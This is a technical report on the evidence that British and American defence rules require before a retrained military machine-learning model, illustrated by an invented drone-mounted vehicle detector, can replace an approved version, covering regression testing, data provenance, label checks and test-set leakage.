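# Updating military AI models: the evidence a safety case needs

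## What a safety case is and why a model update reopens it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The nuclear, offshore oil and railway industries use safety cases, and British military aviation requires them. They have recently been applied to systems that contain machine learning, where developers train a program on examples instead of writing rules for it. These systems tend to change. When a team retrains the model on new data, adjusts its settings or moves it to a different processor, somebody has to decide whether the argument for the old version still holds for the new one.

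The definition above follows a British defence standard, Def Stan 00-056, as quoted in ASEMS's *12. Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Ministry of Defence's online guidance on safety in procurement. The guidance separates the safety case, which is the whole body of argument and evidence, from the safety case report, which summarises it at a given point in the project. The two are easy to confuse, which can do harm after an update because a signed report may stay unchanged when the safety case no longer describes the system in use.

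From early on, safety cases were meant to be kept up to date. In 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry led to regulations that required offshore operators to produce safety cases, and the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* cites his view that a safety case "should not be seen as a one-off exercise".

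### Claim, argument, evidence and context

The manual works through an example that doesn't involve machine learning. The claim is that an aircraft's crew are current, meaning they have practised their tasks recently enough to perform them safely. The argument is that every flight must be authorised, and that whoever authorises it first checks each person's flying record against a published minimum. The evidence includes the orders that set the minimum, proof that the squadron's tracking tool is accurate, and records of supervisors' monthly logbook checks. The context is the set of tasks and places the claim covers. A crew that is current for ordinary flying may still need separate training and practice before using night-vision equipment.

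The manual borrows a point from Tim Kelly, who wrote his study of safety cases at the University of York: a safety case needs both evidence and an argument that explains what the evidence shows. In practice, the missing part seems more often to be the argument. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod in Afghanistan, complained of "warehouses of inaccessible and impenetrable paper". Such records are especially unhelpful when something changes, because if nobody wrote down which claim a test report supports, nobody can tell which claims are in doubt once the report goes out of date.

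### The running example: a vehicle detector on a drone

Every later section uses the following invented example. A surveillance drone carries a camera and a model that draws a box around each vehicle in the images and labels it as a car, lorry, bus, ambulance or military vehicle. An analyst on the ground works from the marked images. The most serious error is to miss or mislabel an ambulance, because the laws of war protect medical vehicles and others may act on what the analyst reports.

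Version 1.4 of the detector is in service and approved for daylight use over ground without snow. Its developers retrain it with added winter images to make version 1.5, which is meant to work over snow as well. Later, the drone gets a new onboard processor.

The detector is a very large formula. The input is an image, which for a single high-definition video frame means over six million numbers, and the output is a set of boxes and labels. In between are the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine which output each image produces. Training is the process that sets them. Developers collect n images x₁ to xₙ with correct answers y₁ to yₙ, choose a penalty ℓ for wrong answers, and let a computer adjust the weights w until the average penalty is small:

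L(w) = (1/n) × [ℓ(h_w(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h_w(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here h_w(x) is the model's answer for image x when its weights are w. Nobody chooses the weights by hand or can usefully read them afterwards.

### Requirements, tests and the operational design domain

Verification means checking that the model meets its written requirements, and validation means checking that those were the right requirements to write. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. The car needs to detect a sign correctly in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it. Developers cannot train a model directly against this requirement, so the paper converts it, together with limits on false alarms and position errors, into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines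 how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are real and how accurately it places boxes around the signs. Verification is then running the model on test images to see whether it reaches 0.90, and validation is showing that a model with that score would satisfy the original safety requirements.

The drone's detector could meet a requirement that is itself wrong. Suppose the requirement sets a minimum score averaged over all images of vehicles. Ambulances are rare, so a model could comfortably exceed the minimum while labelling many of them as lorries. A sound test would still pass this model, because the fault is in the requirement. Under ASEMS, a safety case should therefore contain evidence that the system meets its requirements and that those requirements are right.

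Machine-learning developers use the term "validation set" for a portion of their own data that they use to tune the model while building it. This has little to do with validation in the safety engineer's sense. The most important data for approval is the independent test set, which consists of labelled cases kept from the developers and used to judge the finished model. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, calls this verification data.

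The context of a claim about a model is largely its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. The designers specify these conditions in advance, and tests must show that the model performs acceptably across them. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list six features of those conditions, including four levels of rain, four of fog and three of ambient light. The six features give 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. Adding three levels of snow cover would triple the number to 5,184. A claim that the updated model also works in winter therefore covers many more combinations, and a set of snowy pictures would test only a small part of them.

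### Why a small update is hard to confine

The developers of version 1.5 want to change only how the detector performs over snow, but training gives them no direct way to do that. When they add m winter images, the computer minimises an average over n + m images instead of n. The weights that suit the old average will generally not suit the new one, so they change. Most weights affect the answer for most images, so a change that helps with a lorry in a snowfield may also alter the answer for an ambulance on a dry road in June. No term in the formula requires the new model to keep the old model's correct answers, so training can introduce a few new mistakes if doing so lowers the average.

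A higher accuracy score can hide new mistakes. Suppose the old model gets 100 images wrong in a test of 1,000. The retrained model gets 40 of those right, but gets 10 wrong that the old model got right. Errors fall from 100 to 70 and accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, yet all 10 new errors could be on images of ambulances.

Training also usually involves random choices, such as the order in which the computer works through the images. Paterson and colleagues note that each model is distinct as a result. Even retraining on exactly the same data would therefore give a different model.

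Developers can limit how much retraining disturbs a model's existing behavior by holding most of the weights fixed and retraining the rest, or by adding a penalty for departing from the old answers. These measures probably help, sometimes a great deal. But they don't prove that the model still gets a given ambulance image right, because the weights that change can affect images from any season. The effect of each retraining therefore has to be measured.

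A patch to one function in ordinary software can also affect distant functions by changing the timing, memory use or shared code they depend on, so engineers rerun old tests after a patch. If the drone's flight software must stop it climbing above a set height, an engineer on a well-documented safety project can also follow that requirement through the design to particular lines of code and their tests. When those lines change, the engineer can look up what else uses them. This record may be incomplete, but the detector has no equivalent, because no line of code corresponds to the rule that a white van with a red cross on its roof is an ambulance.

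The University of York's *The importance of intent* explains that in machine learning the training data encodes the desired behaviour, so the technique is useful when people can collect examples of what they want but cannot describe it precisely. A team that could write full requirements for recognising an ambulance from the air would need a learned model much less.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, Dstl, list this difficulty among the doubts to be resolved when a system changes. They propose analysing what the change affects, then running regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to find out whether performance has dropped. That seems right, though tests show only that the model worked on the cases tested. They give weaker assurance than tracing a requirement to its code, which can show why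 a function works.

The same report distinguishes a reason to believe that a claim is false (a rebutting defeater) from a reason to doubt the support for it (an undercutting defeater). Retraining is an undercutting defeater. Nothing about the winter images suggests that version 1.5 is worse at finding ambulances, and it may well be better. But the test report in the file is about version 1.4, which has different weights, so it supports no claim about version 1.5 until someone gives a reason to think its results apply to the new model.

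Discarding the whole safety case would be wasteful, because version 1.5 shares most of its training data with version 1.4 and much of the surrounding argument, such as how analysts use the images, may be unchanged. Under ASEMS, a contractor relying on earlier experience with a system should demonstrate that this experience applies to the updated one. The Military Aviation Authority's manual takes a similar approach to new environments. If the existing argument and evidence already cover the new conditions, the owner of the safety case can widen its context. If they don't, the owner builds a further argument about the difference and gathers evidence to support it.

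Refusing every update would not be safe either. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that leaving a system unchanged can be riskier than updating it, for example when it has a known critical flaw, and they want teams to examine both options. If commanders are going to fly the drone over snow regardless, keeping version 1.4 means using a detector outside the conditions it was approved for.

### How far an update reaches

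Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML*, divide the life of a learned model into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. Adding winter images reopens the work from data management onwards. Fitting a new processor to the drone leaves the data and training unchanged but reopens deployment. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, define a machine-learning component as the model together with the hardware and software that run it. On that definition, the new processor makes a new component, which is easy to miss because the model hasn't changed.

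An update can also affect safety cases that other people own. The argument for one system may assume that another is in a certain configuration, and ASEMS's *1.1. Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* advises safety engineers to write down such dependencies. If the safety case for the analysts' ground station assumes version 1.4 of the detector, its owner needs to know about version 1.5 before it arrives.

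This assumes that the detector stays the same between approved updates. Such a model is frozen. Its developers train it, fix its weights, test it and release it, and it learns nothing in flight. Other models keep adjusting their weights in service as data comes in. Their test reports start to go out of date as soon as the system is switched on, and there may be no point at which to make a release decision. For these models, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest setting limits in advance on how far the parameters may move and using a separate monitor to track performance throughout. From here on, this report deals mainly with frozen models. The published methods are also strongest for these, since the York guidance concentrates on models trained before deployment.

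### What an approver has to ask

Before version 1.5 flies, the person with authority to release it should be able to answer these questions.

1. Which rules apply to the update, and who may accept the risk? In Britain the rules include JSP 936 and a Military Aviation Authority notice.
2. Where did the training and test images come from, and did the developers ever see the test images?
3. Exactly which model, settings, software and hardware did the team test, and can the operators return to version 1.4 if the new version proves worse?
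4. Which claims in the safety case does the change affect, and which of the older evidence still supports them?
5. Which earlier tests did the team repeat, and how large a loss had it agreed to accept before it saw the results?
6. Did the tests include enough cases, and above all enough ambulances, to support the figures in the safety case?
7. Do the results hold on the processor and camera that the drone will carry, and in the conditions it will meet?
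8. If a commercial supplier built the model, what did the supplier change, and how much of that can the buyer check?
9. What does the evidence leave unknown, and is the release still justified with that much unknown?

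## What British and American defence rules require of an updated model

British and American defence policies both require new evidence when a team retrains a model, though neither makes the team start over. The evidence serves different purposes. British policy places duties on project teams and whoever owns the risk, and the results feed a safety case. The main American document on testing AI requires programme managers and test organisations to find out whether the changed system still does its job.

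### JSP 936 and the force of "must"

A Joint Service Publication (JSP) sets policy across the Ministry of Defence. JSP 936 covers AI, and its public part, Part 1, is *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The ministry's first example of what is in scope is object detection software for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, so the policy clearly covers the drone's vehicle detector.

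Part 1 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice, which a team has to consider and apply as far as its circumstances allow. The ministry accepts that some AI applications can't comply with every requirement. A team in that position may tailor the requirements if it assesses and manages the extra risk, so failing to meet one of the duties below doesn't automatically bar it from fielding its model. The cover note describes the publication as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A year later, in the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), officials judged the department's own progress on responsible AI to be at a formative stage.

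### What retraining sets off

All data that influences the model's output, including the winter images behind version 1.5, must be under configuration management (paragraph 162). This means identifying each item, controlling changes to it and recording its versions. The controls on the data must match those on the model. The team fails to meet this requirement if it can name the exact version of the model but can't say which winter images went into it.

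Paragraph 172 is the most direct statement in JSP 936 about updates. It requires a team that updates a model, for example by training it on new data, to test both existing and new behaviour. For version 1.5, the new behaviour is finding vehicles over snow, and the existing behaviour is everything version 1.4 could already do on a dry road in June. The ministry wants to know that the update achieved its purpose and didn't cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on new material destroys something the model had already learned. It names regression testing as one way to check, but leaves the choice of tests to the team.

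Paragraph 172 alone would let a team rerun ten easy summer images and claim to have tested existing behaviour. Paragraph 170 prevents most of this by requiring tests to cover the whole operational design domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases, and version 1.5's domain includes both seasons. The team must also show that the model behaves safely on inputs from outside the domain, such as images taken after dark. But justifying the amount of testing, for instance with figures on how much of the domain the tests covered, is only a "should". That seems the wrong way round for a retrained model, because an approver can easily confirm that tests took place but has much more trouble judging whether there were enough of them.

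The section on human-centred design requires users to take part in testing, including after a software update or retraining (paragraph 122). This duty is easy to overlook because it is well away from the paragraphs on testing. For the drone, it means that analysts must take part in testing version 1.5. They may have learned over many months that version 1.4 tends to confuse ambulances with lorries, and adjusted for it. If version 1.5 confuses ambulances with buses, it could score better than version 1.4 and still mislead them more often.

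### Changed hardware and monitoring in service

Separate paragraphs cover the new onboard processor. If a team demonstrates performance on something other than the final operational system, it must analyse, understand and mitigate the differences between the two (paragraph 175). This applies when a developer tests the detector on a laboratory workstation, and when a model moves between operational systems with differing build standards (different hardware or inputs).

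Under paragraph 176, a team that makes a "substantive" modification to a system already hosting a model must demonstrate that performance is still satisfactory. The ministry gives processors and operating systems as examples, so the drone's new processor requires a demonstration even though the detector's weights haven't changed. A new camera driver is harder to classify because the ministry doesn't define "substantive" beyond its examples. A cautious team would treat a change as substantive until a comparison of the model's outputs before and after it suggests otherwise.

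Once the detector is flying, somebody must monitor both the operating environment, to confirm that the system stays within its approved conditions (paragraph 179), and the model's performance (paragraph 180). The environment is usually easier to monitor. Weather records and flight logs will show whether a drone with version 1.4 has been flying over snow. Measuring performance requires knowing what was really in the images, so someone has to check a sample of the detector's labels against analysts' judgements or other sources.

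JSP 936 requires monitoring at an "appropriate" rate. The policy covers everything from personnel chatbots to autonomous vehicles, so no single rate would fit, but a busy unit can settle on a very low one. The think tank CSIS found in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) that the ministry had not yet turned its duties on monitoring and modification into concrete contract terms. A project can set its own terms by writing down, before release, how many images analysts will check each month and what error rate would lead them to withdraw the detector.

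Processes must be in place to keep assuring the behaviour of any model that a team intends to modify, and these processes should include steps to understand and manage changes in risk (paragraph 181). This requirement applies to the detector because its developers planned a winter version, and they need an update procedure in place before they need that version.

### Who may accept the risk

Under JSP 936, risk owners must judge throughout a model's life whether the evidence is adequate. Before a team reuses a model, which the Ministry of Defence says includes retraining it, the risk owner must be satisfied that they have enough information to understand the risk of using it (paragraph 166). The information should include the model's assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses. This matters for version 1.5 because it may inherit faults from version 1.4 that the winter images did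 not correct.

Each of the ministry's component organisations also has a responsible AI senior officer. The Ministry of Defence's 2025 report explains that these officers make sure suitable governance and escalation routes exist. They don't develop, test or certify systems. A project manages most of its own risks, and its senior responsible owner passes the more serious ones upwards. A favourable annual statement from the responsible AI senior officer is therefore not evidence that version 1.5 is fit to fly.

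### From the directive to the Defence Standards

JSP 936 requires a team to analyse any safety risks specific to its AI and include them in the wider safety cases they affect (paragraph 191). The team must then manage those risks throughout the model's life, "where appropriate" by demonstrating compliance with two Defence Standards (paragraph 192).

Defence Standard 00-055 covers the safety of programmable elements, the parts of a system that run software or something like it. The Ministry of Defence calls it the primary standard for software. The only kind of AI it currently addresses is machine learning, which is enough for the detector. Defence Standard 00-056 covers safety management for the whole system and contains the definition of a safety case quoted earlier. The ministry points to it because a model can affect the world only through the system around it. The detector, for example,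 can contribute to harm only through the drone, the analyst and whoever acts on the analyst's report.

Retraining changes the programmable element, so the evidence about the detector must be renewed under 00-055. The drone's overall safety case under 00-056 needs review wherever it relies on that evidence. The claim that analysts will recognise protected vehicles relies on it, though the claim that the drone won't fall on people beneath it probably doesn't. Both standards generally bind a supplier through its contract, so someone also has to check which editions the contract names.

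The ministry acknowledges that engineers often can't trace a learned model to detailed requirements as they would ordinary software. It instead requires the team to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement (paragraph 144). Adding snow to the detector's conditions changes the data requirements, so the team has to make this argument again for version 1.5.

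Version 1.1 of Part 1 dates from November 2024. The ministry has committed to reviewing it at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026. There is no public sign of a replacement yet, and CSIS still treats Part 1 as the ministry's AI directive, but anyone citing paragraph numbers should check that they haven't changed.

Part 2 was meant to supply the guidance, including advice on AI lifecycles. *Supporting Resources*, a page in a training tool created with Dstl, lists Part 2 as an ethical risk assessment toolkit that the public can't currently obtain, so outsiders can't tell how much it helps with updates. Suppliers do have the Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which supports JSP 936. Whittaker writes in *AI and Defence*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, that the handbook includes templates for model cards. These short documents record a model's purpose,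 performance, risks and limitations, and teams are supposed to update them as the model changes.

### The Military Aviation Authority's notice

The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* is a regulatory notice, dated 10 October 2025, that gives guidance but creates no new regulation. The authority wrote it for AI that influences an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features, but suggests the principles may be useful elsewhere.

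The vehicle detector doesn't steer the drone, so the notice probably doesn't cover it directly. That would change if a software update let the drone follow a vehicle on its own. The detector would then influence the flight path, perhaps without any change to its weights. Every update therefore requires a check of which rules apply, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

For early uses of machine learning in aircraft, the authority recommends training a model on large, high-quality datasets, then keeping it fixed for integration and use within a defined operational design domain. Systems that adjust their behaviour in flight would bring "significant certification challenges" if they performed safety-related functions. For uncrewed aircraft that don't need full certification, the authority expects such systems to leave a gap in assurance, and it mentions manual overrides and "kill" switches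 as ways to compensate. How closely these aircraft are scrutinised depends partly on the risk to other people's lives, and the authority advises developers to contact it early.

The authority also recommends that engineers use traditional methods to build safety monitors that limit what the whole system can do. On a drone that follows vehicles, a monitor could be a short program that stops the aircraft from leaving a set area or dropping below a set height, whatever the detector outputs. Engineers can trace that program to its requirements in the usual way. The evidence for it also holds up well when the detector changes, since the height limit works the same with version 1.4 or version 1.5. But the monitor only limits where the drone flies, so it can't correct the label when the detector misidentifies an ambulance.

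The authority is blunter than the ministry about testing. It observes that nobody can test an AI component in every foreseeable operating condition, and that testing is "no substitute for appropriate development assurance". Development assurance is confidence that comes from how developers built a system, including the requirements they set, the data and methods they chose and the checks they made. If a supplier delivered version 1.5 with excellent test results but no account of how it trained the model, the evidence would be incomplete in the authority's view.

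Development assurance can find problems that tests can't. For example, records of the winter images could show that they all came from the same two valleys, which a test set from those valleys would never reveal. But a careful training process doesn't show that a particular set of weights is right, and nobody can read the model's inner workings to check. The tests are at least run on the model that will fly. The authority doesn't claim that development assurance and testing together remove all doubt. It wants developers to acknowledge that an AI component may behave anomalously, mitigate the effects, and keep looking, while the system is in service, for evidence that it is unsafe.

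### The American manual on operational testing

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers operational testing, in which users try a whole system in realistic conditions, and live fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. For AI, the department includes attempts to poison a model's data or deceive the model in live fire testing.

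The test plan for an American programme with a detector like the drone's must state when, how and how often developers train the model, and whether they do so during test events. It must identify the testing, regression and validation processes that retraining requires. It must also use data and model versioning to show how the AI's inputs or outputs have changed over time. If developers retrained the detector halfway through a two-week trial, the results from each week would come from a different model, and averaging them would not measure the performance of either.

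The plan must also identify which aspects of the system's performance are changing and how those changes relate to earlier tests. This is similar to the British duty to test existing and new behaviour, but the American wording gives the plan's author more discretion. The department wants testers to automate functional and regression tests as far as possible, which makes frequent retesting practical.

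American programme managers must prepare a strategy for maintaining the system after it enters service, including the criteria that will trigger new operational tests. JSP 936 is much less specific about this duty. A separate monitoring plan must identify changes in the design or the environment that may require more testing. The US Department of Defense sets no thresholds, so each programme writes its own. For the drone, the manager might decide that any change to the weights triggers the full set of automated tests, and that adding snow to the approved conditions triggers a flying trial with analysts. It helps to settle these criteria early, because once version 1.5 is ready and a unit is waiting for it, the manager has a strong incentive to decide that the change is too small to need a trial.

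Under the manual, test organisations must support the monitoring and governance of fielded systems. The department gives the ability to revert to a prior version, or to a safer mode, as one example of what this involves. This implies that reversion should be possible, but the manual doesn't plainly require every programme to provide it. The British paragraphs on use and modification don't mention reversion.

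The manual does not apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content and includes the language models behind chatbots. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results as it tries things out. The department concentrates on supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answers during training, and plans to extend the manual when test procedures for the other kinds mature. The manual covers the detector because it learns from labelled images. If the programme added a language model to write the analyst's report, the manual would not cover that model, even though its mistakes could do as much harm as a wrong label. JSP 936 does not exclude either technology, and the ministry lists examples of both as in scope.

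The department issued a new AI strategy memo in January 2026, so before relying on the December 2024 text, a programme should check on the department's directives website that it is still in force.

### Developmental tests and system safety

Developers and engineers run developmental tests while they are still building and changing a system, before operational testers take over. The US Department of Defense's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (February 2025) covers this stage for AI-enabled systems, and a guidebook on autonomous systems followed in September 2025. Both documents are guidance. The *TE of AIES Guidebook* explains why a team can't simply test everything again. Small changes in an input can alter a model's output, the output depends in complex ways on the training data, the model has a very large number of adjustable parameters, and configurations change rapidly. This supports the view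 that a team releasing a new detector every month has to choose which tests to repeat.

American programmes handle system safety largely through a separate standard, MIL-STD-882. Edition E dates from 2012 and was amended in 2023, and a programme needs to check which edition its contract names and whether a newer one has appeared. Engineers using the standard list the ways a system could cause harm and grade each hazard by severity and probability. For software, they also consider how much control it has over the hazard. A detector whose labels an analyst reviews has less control than one that triggers an action by itself, so the standard would require less rigorous work on it. More serious risks have to be accepted by more senior officials. If version 1.5 were more likely to mislabel an ambulance, that hazard's grade could rise, and a more senior official could have to sign for it.

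The operational test manual requires each programme's overall test strategy to include a plan for evaluating safety in functions where AI is critical. Test organisations must also work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them access to the system's safety documents. The manual doesn't list MIL-STD-882 among its references.

### The duties side by side

| Duty after or in preparation for an update | British source | American source | Binding force |
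|---|---|---|---|
| Control and record versions of the data | JSP 936, paragraph 162 | DoD Manual 5000.101, 4.1.b(3) | "Must" in both |
| Test old and new behaviour | JSP 936, paragraph 172 | Manual, 4.1.b(3)–(4) | "Must" in both; the American duty is to identify regression processes and relate changes to earlier tests |
| Involve users in testing | JSP 936, paragraph 122 | Manual, 3.2.b(3) | "Must" in both; only the British text mentions retraining here |
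| Account for differences between test and operational hardware | JSP 936, paragraphs 175–176 | Manual, 3.2.b(3) | "Must" in both |
| Monitor the model in service | JSP 936, paragraphs 179–180 | Manual, 4.3.b(5)–(6) | "Must" in both |
| Set criteria for new tests | JSP 936, paragraph 181, in general terms | Manual, 3.7.a(3) | "Must" in both; only the American text asks for trigger criteria |
| Be able to return to an earlier version | Not among the paragraphs on use and modification | Manual, 4.3.b(5) | An example within an American "must" |
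| Cover safety risks from AI | JSP 936, paragraphs 191–192; Defence Standards 00-055 and 00-056 | Manual, 4.1.a(10); MIL-STD-882 | "Must" for the policy duties; the standards usually bind through contracts |
| Keep the model fixed and bound the system with conventional monitors | Military Aviation Authority notice, paragraph 7 | No direct counterpart in the manual | Guidance |

### An argument or a test result

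A team that met either the British or the American duties would have done much of the work for the other. The duties differ mainly in how test results are used. If analysts in a winter trial found far more vehicles with version 1.5 than with version 1.4, an American operational tester would have strong evidence that the system is effective. A British risk owner would still have to ask which claim in the safety case the trial supports. If only two ambulances appeared in the trial, it would provide very little evidence about whether analysts will recognise ambulances.

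The American approach can catch problems that a safety argument misses. For example, analysts in the same trial might start to ignore the detector's boxes because it keeps marking snow-covered rocks as cars. A safety case built on laboratory scores could overlook this, because the scores measure the model's performance, not how people use it. JSP 936 does require user testing, but that can be as modest as an afternoon at a desk, whereas an operational test has to put the system into realistic use.

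The British requirement for an argument is probably the more useful starting point for an updated model, because the team must say which earlier results it still relies on and why. The American manual is better on the routine of updating, with its plans for retraining and criteria for new trials. A project under either set of rules can borrow from the other. Neither set specifies how much performance a retrained model may lose in conditions it used to handle, so the team has to propose a limit and the risk owner has to defend it.

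## Showing where the training and test data came from

A limit on how much performance version 1.5 may lose is useful only if the team measures performance on correctly labelled images that the detector was not trained on. The team therefore needs to know the data's provenance, which is the recorded history of where it came from, who changed it and how. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence requires teams to assure and record provenance from collection until the model takes the data in (paragraph 161).

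The team should be able to say which aircraft and camera took each winter image, when, where and for what purpose. It should know who labelled the vehicles, what instructions they followed and how often two labellers agreed. It also needs to know which images were removed, which are artificial, who owns the images, how they are classified and what has changed since.

Small gaps in this history can make poor results hard to explain. *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation* (2025) used 77 labelled videos of drones and traced some poor results to the labels rather than the detector. The suspected cause was that somebody had deleted frames from the start of some videos without moving the labels to match, so that each label described the wrong frame. A record of any deletions would have confirmed this or ruled it out.

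Old data needs to be checked again too. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) requires its principles to hold through "all changes, reuse, re-deployment and re-purposing", which covers the summer images that version 1.5 inherits from version 1.4. If the summer labellers marked vans converted into ambulances as lorries, and the winter labellers marked them as ambulances, version 1.5 would learn from contradictory examples.

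The data's classification and the rights attached to it can limit what the team may do with the finished model. Under JSP 936, a model takes at least the classification of its training data, and combining many images can raise it (paragraph 168). Adding 50 secret images could prevent an uncleared contractor from maintaining the detector. Foreign export controls on the data could also restrict later changes, so the ministry wants teams to assess them (paragraph 204).

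### Four properties, checked on the winter images

JSP 936 recommends, but doesn't require, that teams show their data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate (paragraph 157). The ministry took these properties from a paper by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, who also explain them in online guidance, *Sufficiency of training data*. The drone and the figures below for the winter images are invented. The developers begin with 10,200 images from 34 flights.

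**Relevant** data matches the model's task and the place where it will be used. Pictures of German road signs would not be relevant to a car that drives in Britain. The developers compare the camera, height and viewing angle of each winter flight with those planned for the drone. They find that four flights are helicopter footage taken from low down and to one side, so they remove those 1,200 images, leaving 9,000 images from 30 flights.

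**Complete** data covers the conditions of use in suitable combinations. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of animal pictures in which the background reveals the species. To look for similar patterns, the developers count each type of vehicle by snow cover, light and background. They find no ambulances in falling snow. Most ambulances are parked on cleared hospital roads, while most lorries stand on snow, so the detector could learn to treat bare tarmac as a sign of an ambulance. The team can fly again to fill these gaps or leave falling snow out of the approved conditions.

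**Balanced** data has enough of each class for the model to learn it. The images contain 18,000 labelled vehicles: 11,700 cars, 3,600 lorries, 1,440 buses, 900 military vehicles and 360 ambulances. Ambulances make up 2%, which may match their share of traffic on winter roads but still be too few. The ministry suggests over-representing rare classes for this reason. Developers can show the ambulance images to the model more often, but the 360 labels come from only six ambulances, and repeating them does not add any different ones.

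**Accurate** data reflects what was really there, which depends on the sensor and, above all, on the labels. A second person labels 600 randomly chosen vehicles without seeing the original labels, and agrees with 93% of them. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, since most vehicles are cars. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.93 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47) ≈ 0.87

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both people had assigned labels at random in the proportions above. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.87 is good. But only about 12 of the 600 vehicles are ambulances, so a high kappa is almost no evidence that the two people agreed on those.

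The team therefore has every lorry and ambulance labelled again. The two labellers disagree on 48, and a third person settles these using a log of which vehicles were on the ground. Fourteen vehicles labelled as lorries were ambulances, and eight labelled as ambulances were lorries. If the first 14 errors had stayed in a test set, a detector would have lost marks for recognising those ambulances and gained marks for calling them lorries.

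How labellers settle disagreements can matter a great deal. In an older medical study, Krause and colleagues replaced labels decided by a majority vote of three retinal specialists with labels that the same specialists reached by adjudication. The same model's errors fell by 30%. Labellers can also agree on the wrong answer when snow hides the red cross on an ambulance's roof from both of them. The labelling instructions should require them to use the ground log wherever there is one.

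### Separate sets and their confusing names

Both British and American rules require teams to keep separate datasets for different purposes. The British directive names three sets, and the American manual, DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), names four.

| Use | British name | American name | May developers see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the model's weights | Training data | Training dataset | Yes |
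| Choose settings and decide when to stop training | Test data | Validation dataset | Yes |
| Check the trained model before handing it over | Test data | Test dataset | Yes |
| Judge the finished model independently | Verification data | Independent test dataset | No |

The word "test" is the most likely to mislead. A supplier who reports 94% "on the test set" has probably used images that its own developers could see, and may have used them to choose between several models. An approver should ask who held the images, whatever the supplier calls them.

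The two countries also differ on where the independent images should come from. The US DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a common practice of setting aside 10 to 30% of the original data and dividing that portion between developers and independent testers. The ministry wants verification data collected separately where possible (paragraph 160). Separate collection costs more, but it is much better for version 1.5, because any portion of the developers' images would come from the same valleys as the rest.

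### How neighbouring frames inflate a score

Video makes it easy to contaminate a test by accident. Suppose the drone films a parked ambulance at 25 frames a second, and a developer assigns each frame at random, with an 80% chance of going to training and a 20% chance of going to testing. The chance that both of a test frame's immediate neighbours also went to testing is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test frames have at least one almost identical neighbour in the training data. Information from the test data therefore reaches the model during training, which is called leakage. Keeping only one frame every two seconds helps little if neither the drone nor the ambulance moves much.

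*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) measured the same effect in radio signals used to identify types of drone. The public dataset has four long recordings of each of two types, cut into many short segments. When Shulman split the segments at random, the classifier scored 0.74 on macro-F1, a measure that averages performance across the types. When Shulman held out whole recordings, the score fell to 0.46, which is no better than guessing. The classifier had largely learned to recognise the recordings. A separate breakdown in the paper gives 0.52 for whole recordings, which is also well below 0.74. The exact figure therefore depends on the procedure, and eight recordings are limited evidence for either.

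A simulation in the same paper shows how this happens. Shulman built each artificial segment x from three parts:

x = m + ν + ε

The drone type determines m, the recording determines ν, and ε is random noise. Shulman made the two types so alike that the best possible accuracy on a new recording was about 65%. When the recording had no effect, random splitting gave a fair estimate of 63%. When the recording had a strong effect, random splitting gave 100%, while testing on whole new recordings gave about 50%. The two types still differed, but the classifier had relied on the recording instead. Leakage can therefore hide that a model has learned to recognize recordings rather than drone types.

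More recordings help, but slowly. Shulman proves that a simple linear classifier can memorise which recording belongs to which type until the number of recordings approaches the number of measured features, which was 20 in the simulation. The more flexible classifier still scored 97% under random splitting with 64 recordings. An image detector uses far more than 20 features, so 30 winter flights won't stop it from memorising. The extra recordings did improve the honest estimate, shrinking its margin of error from ±0.13 with two recordings of each type to ±0.03 with 32. For the drone, this suggests that the number of separate flights matters more than the number of frames.

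The remedy is to assign each flight to a single set before anyone trains a model. This can be impossible when data is scarce. Shulman's dataset had only one recording without a drone, so using that background in both training and testing would cause leakage. The winter images would have the same problem if every ambulance appeared on a single flight.

Training and test data can overlap even when they come from separate flights. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) describes "subject leakage", in which the same people appear in the training and test sets. For the detector, the equivalent is the same vehicle appearing in both sets. If one ambulance appears on a Monday flight and a Thursday flight, both flights should go into the same set. So should flights over one car park on one day.

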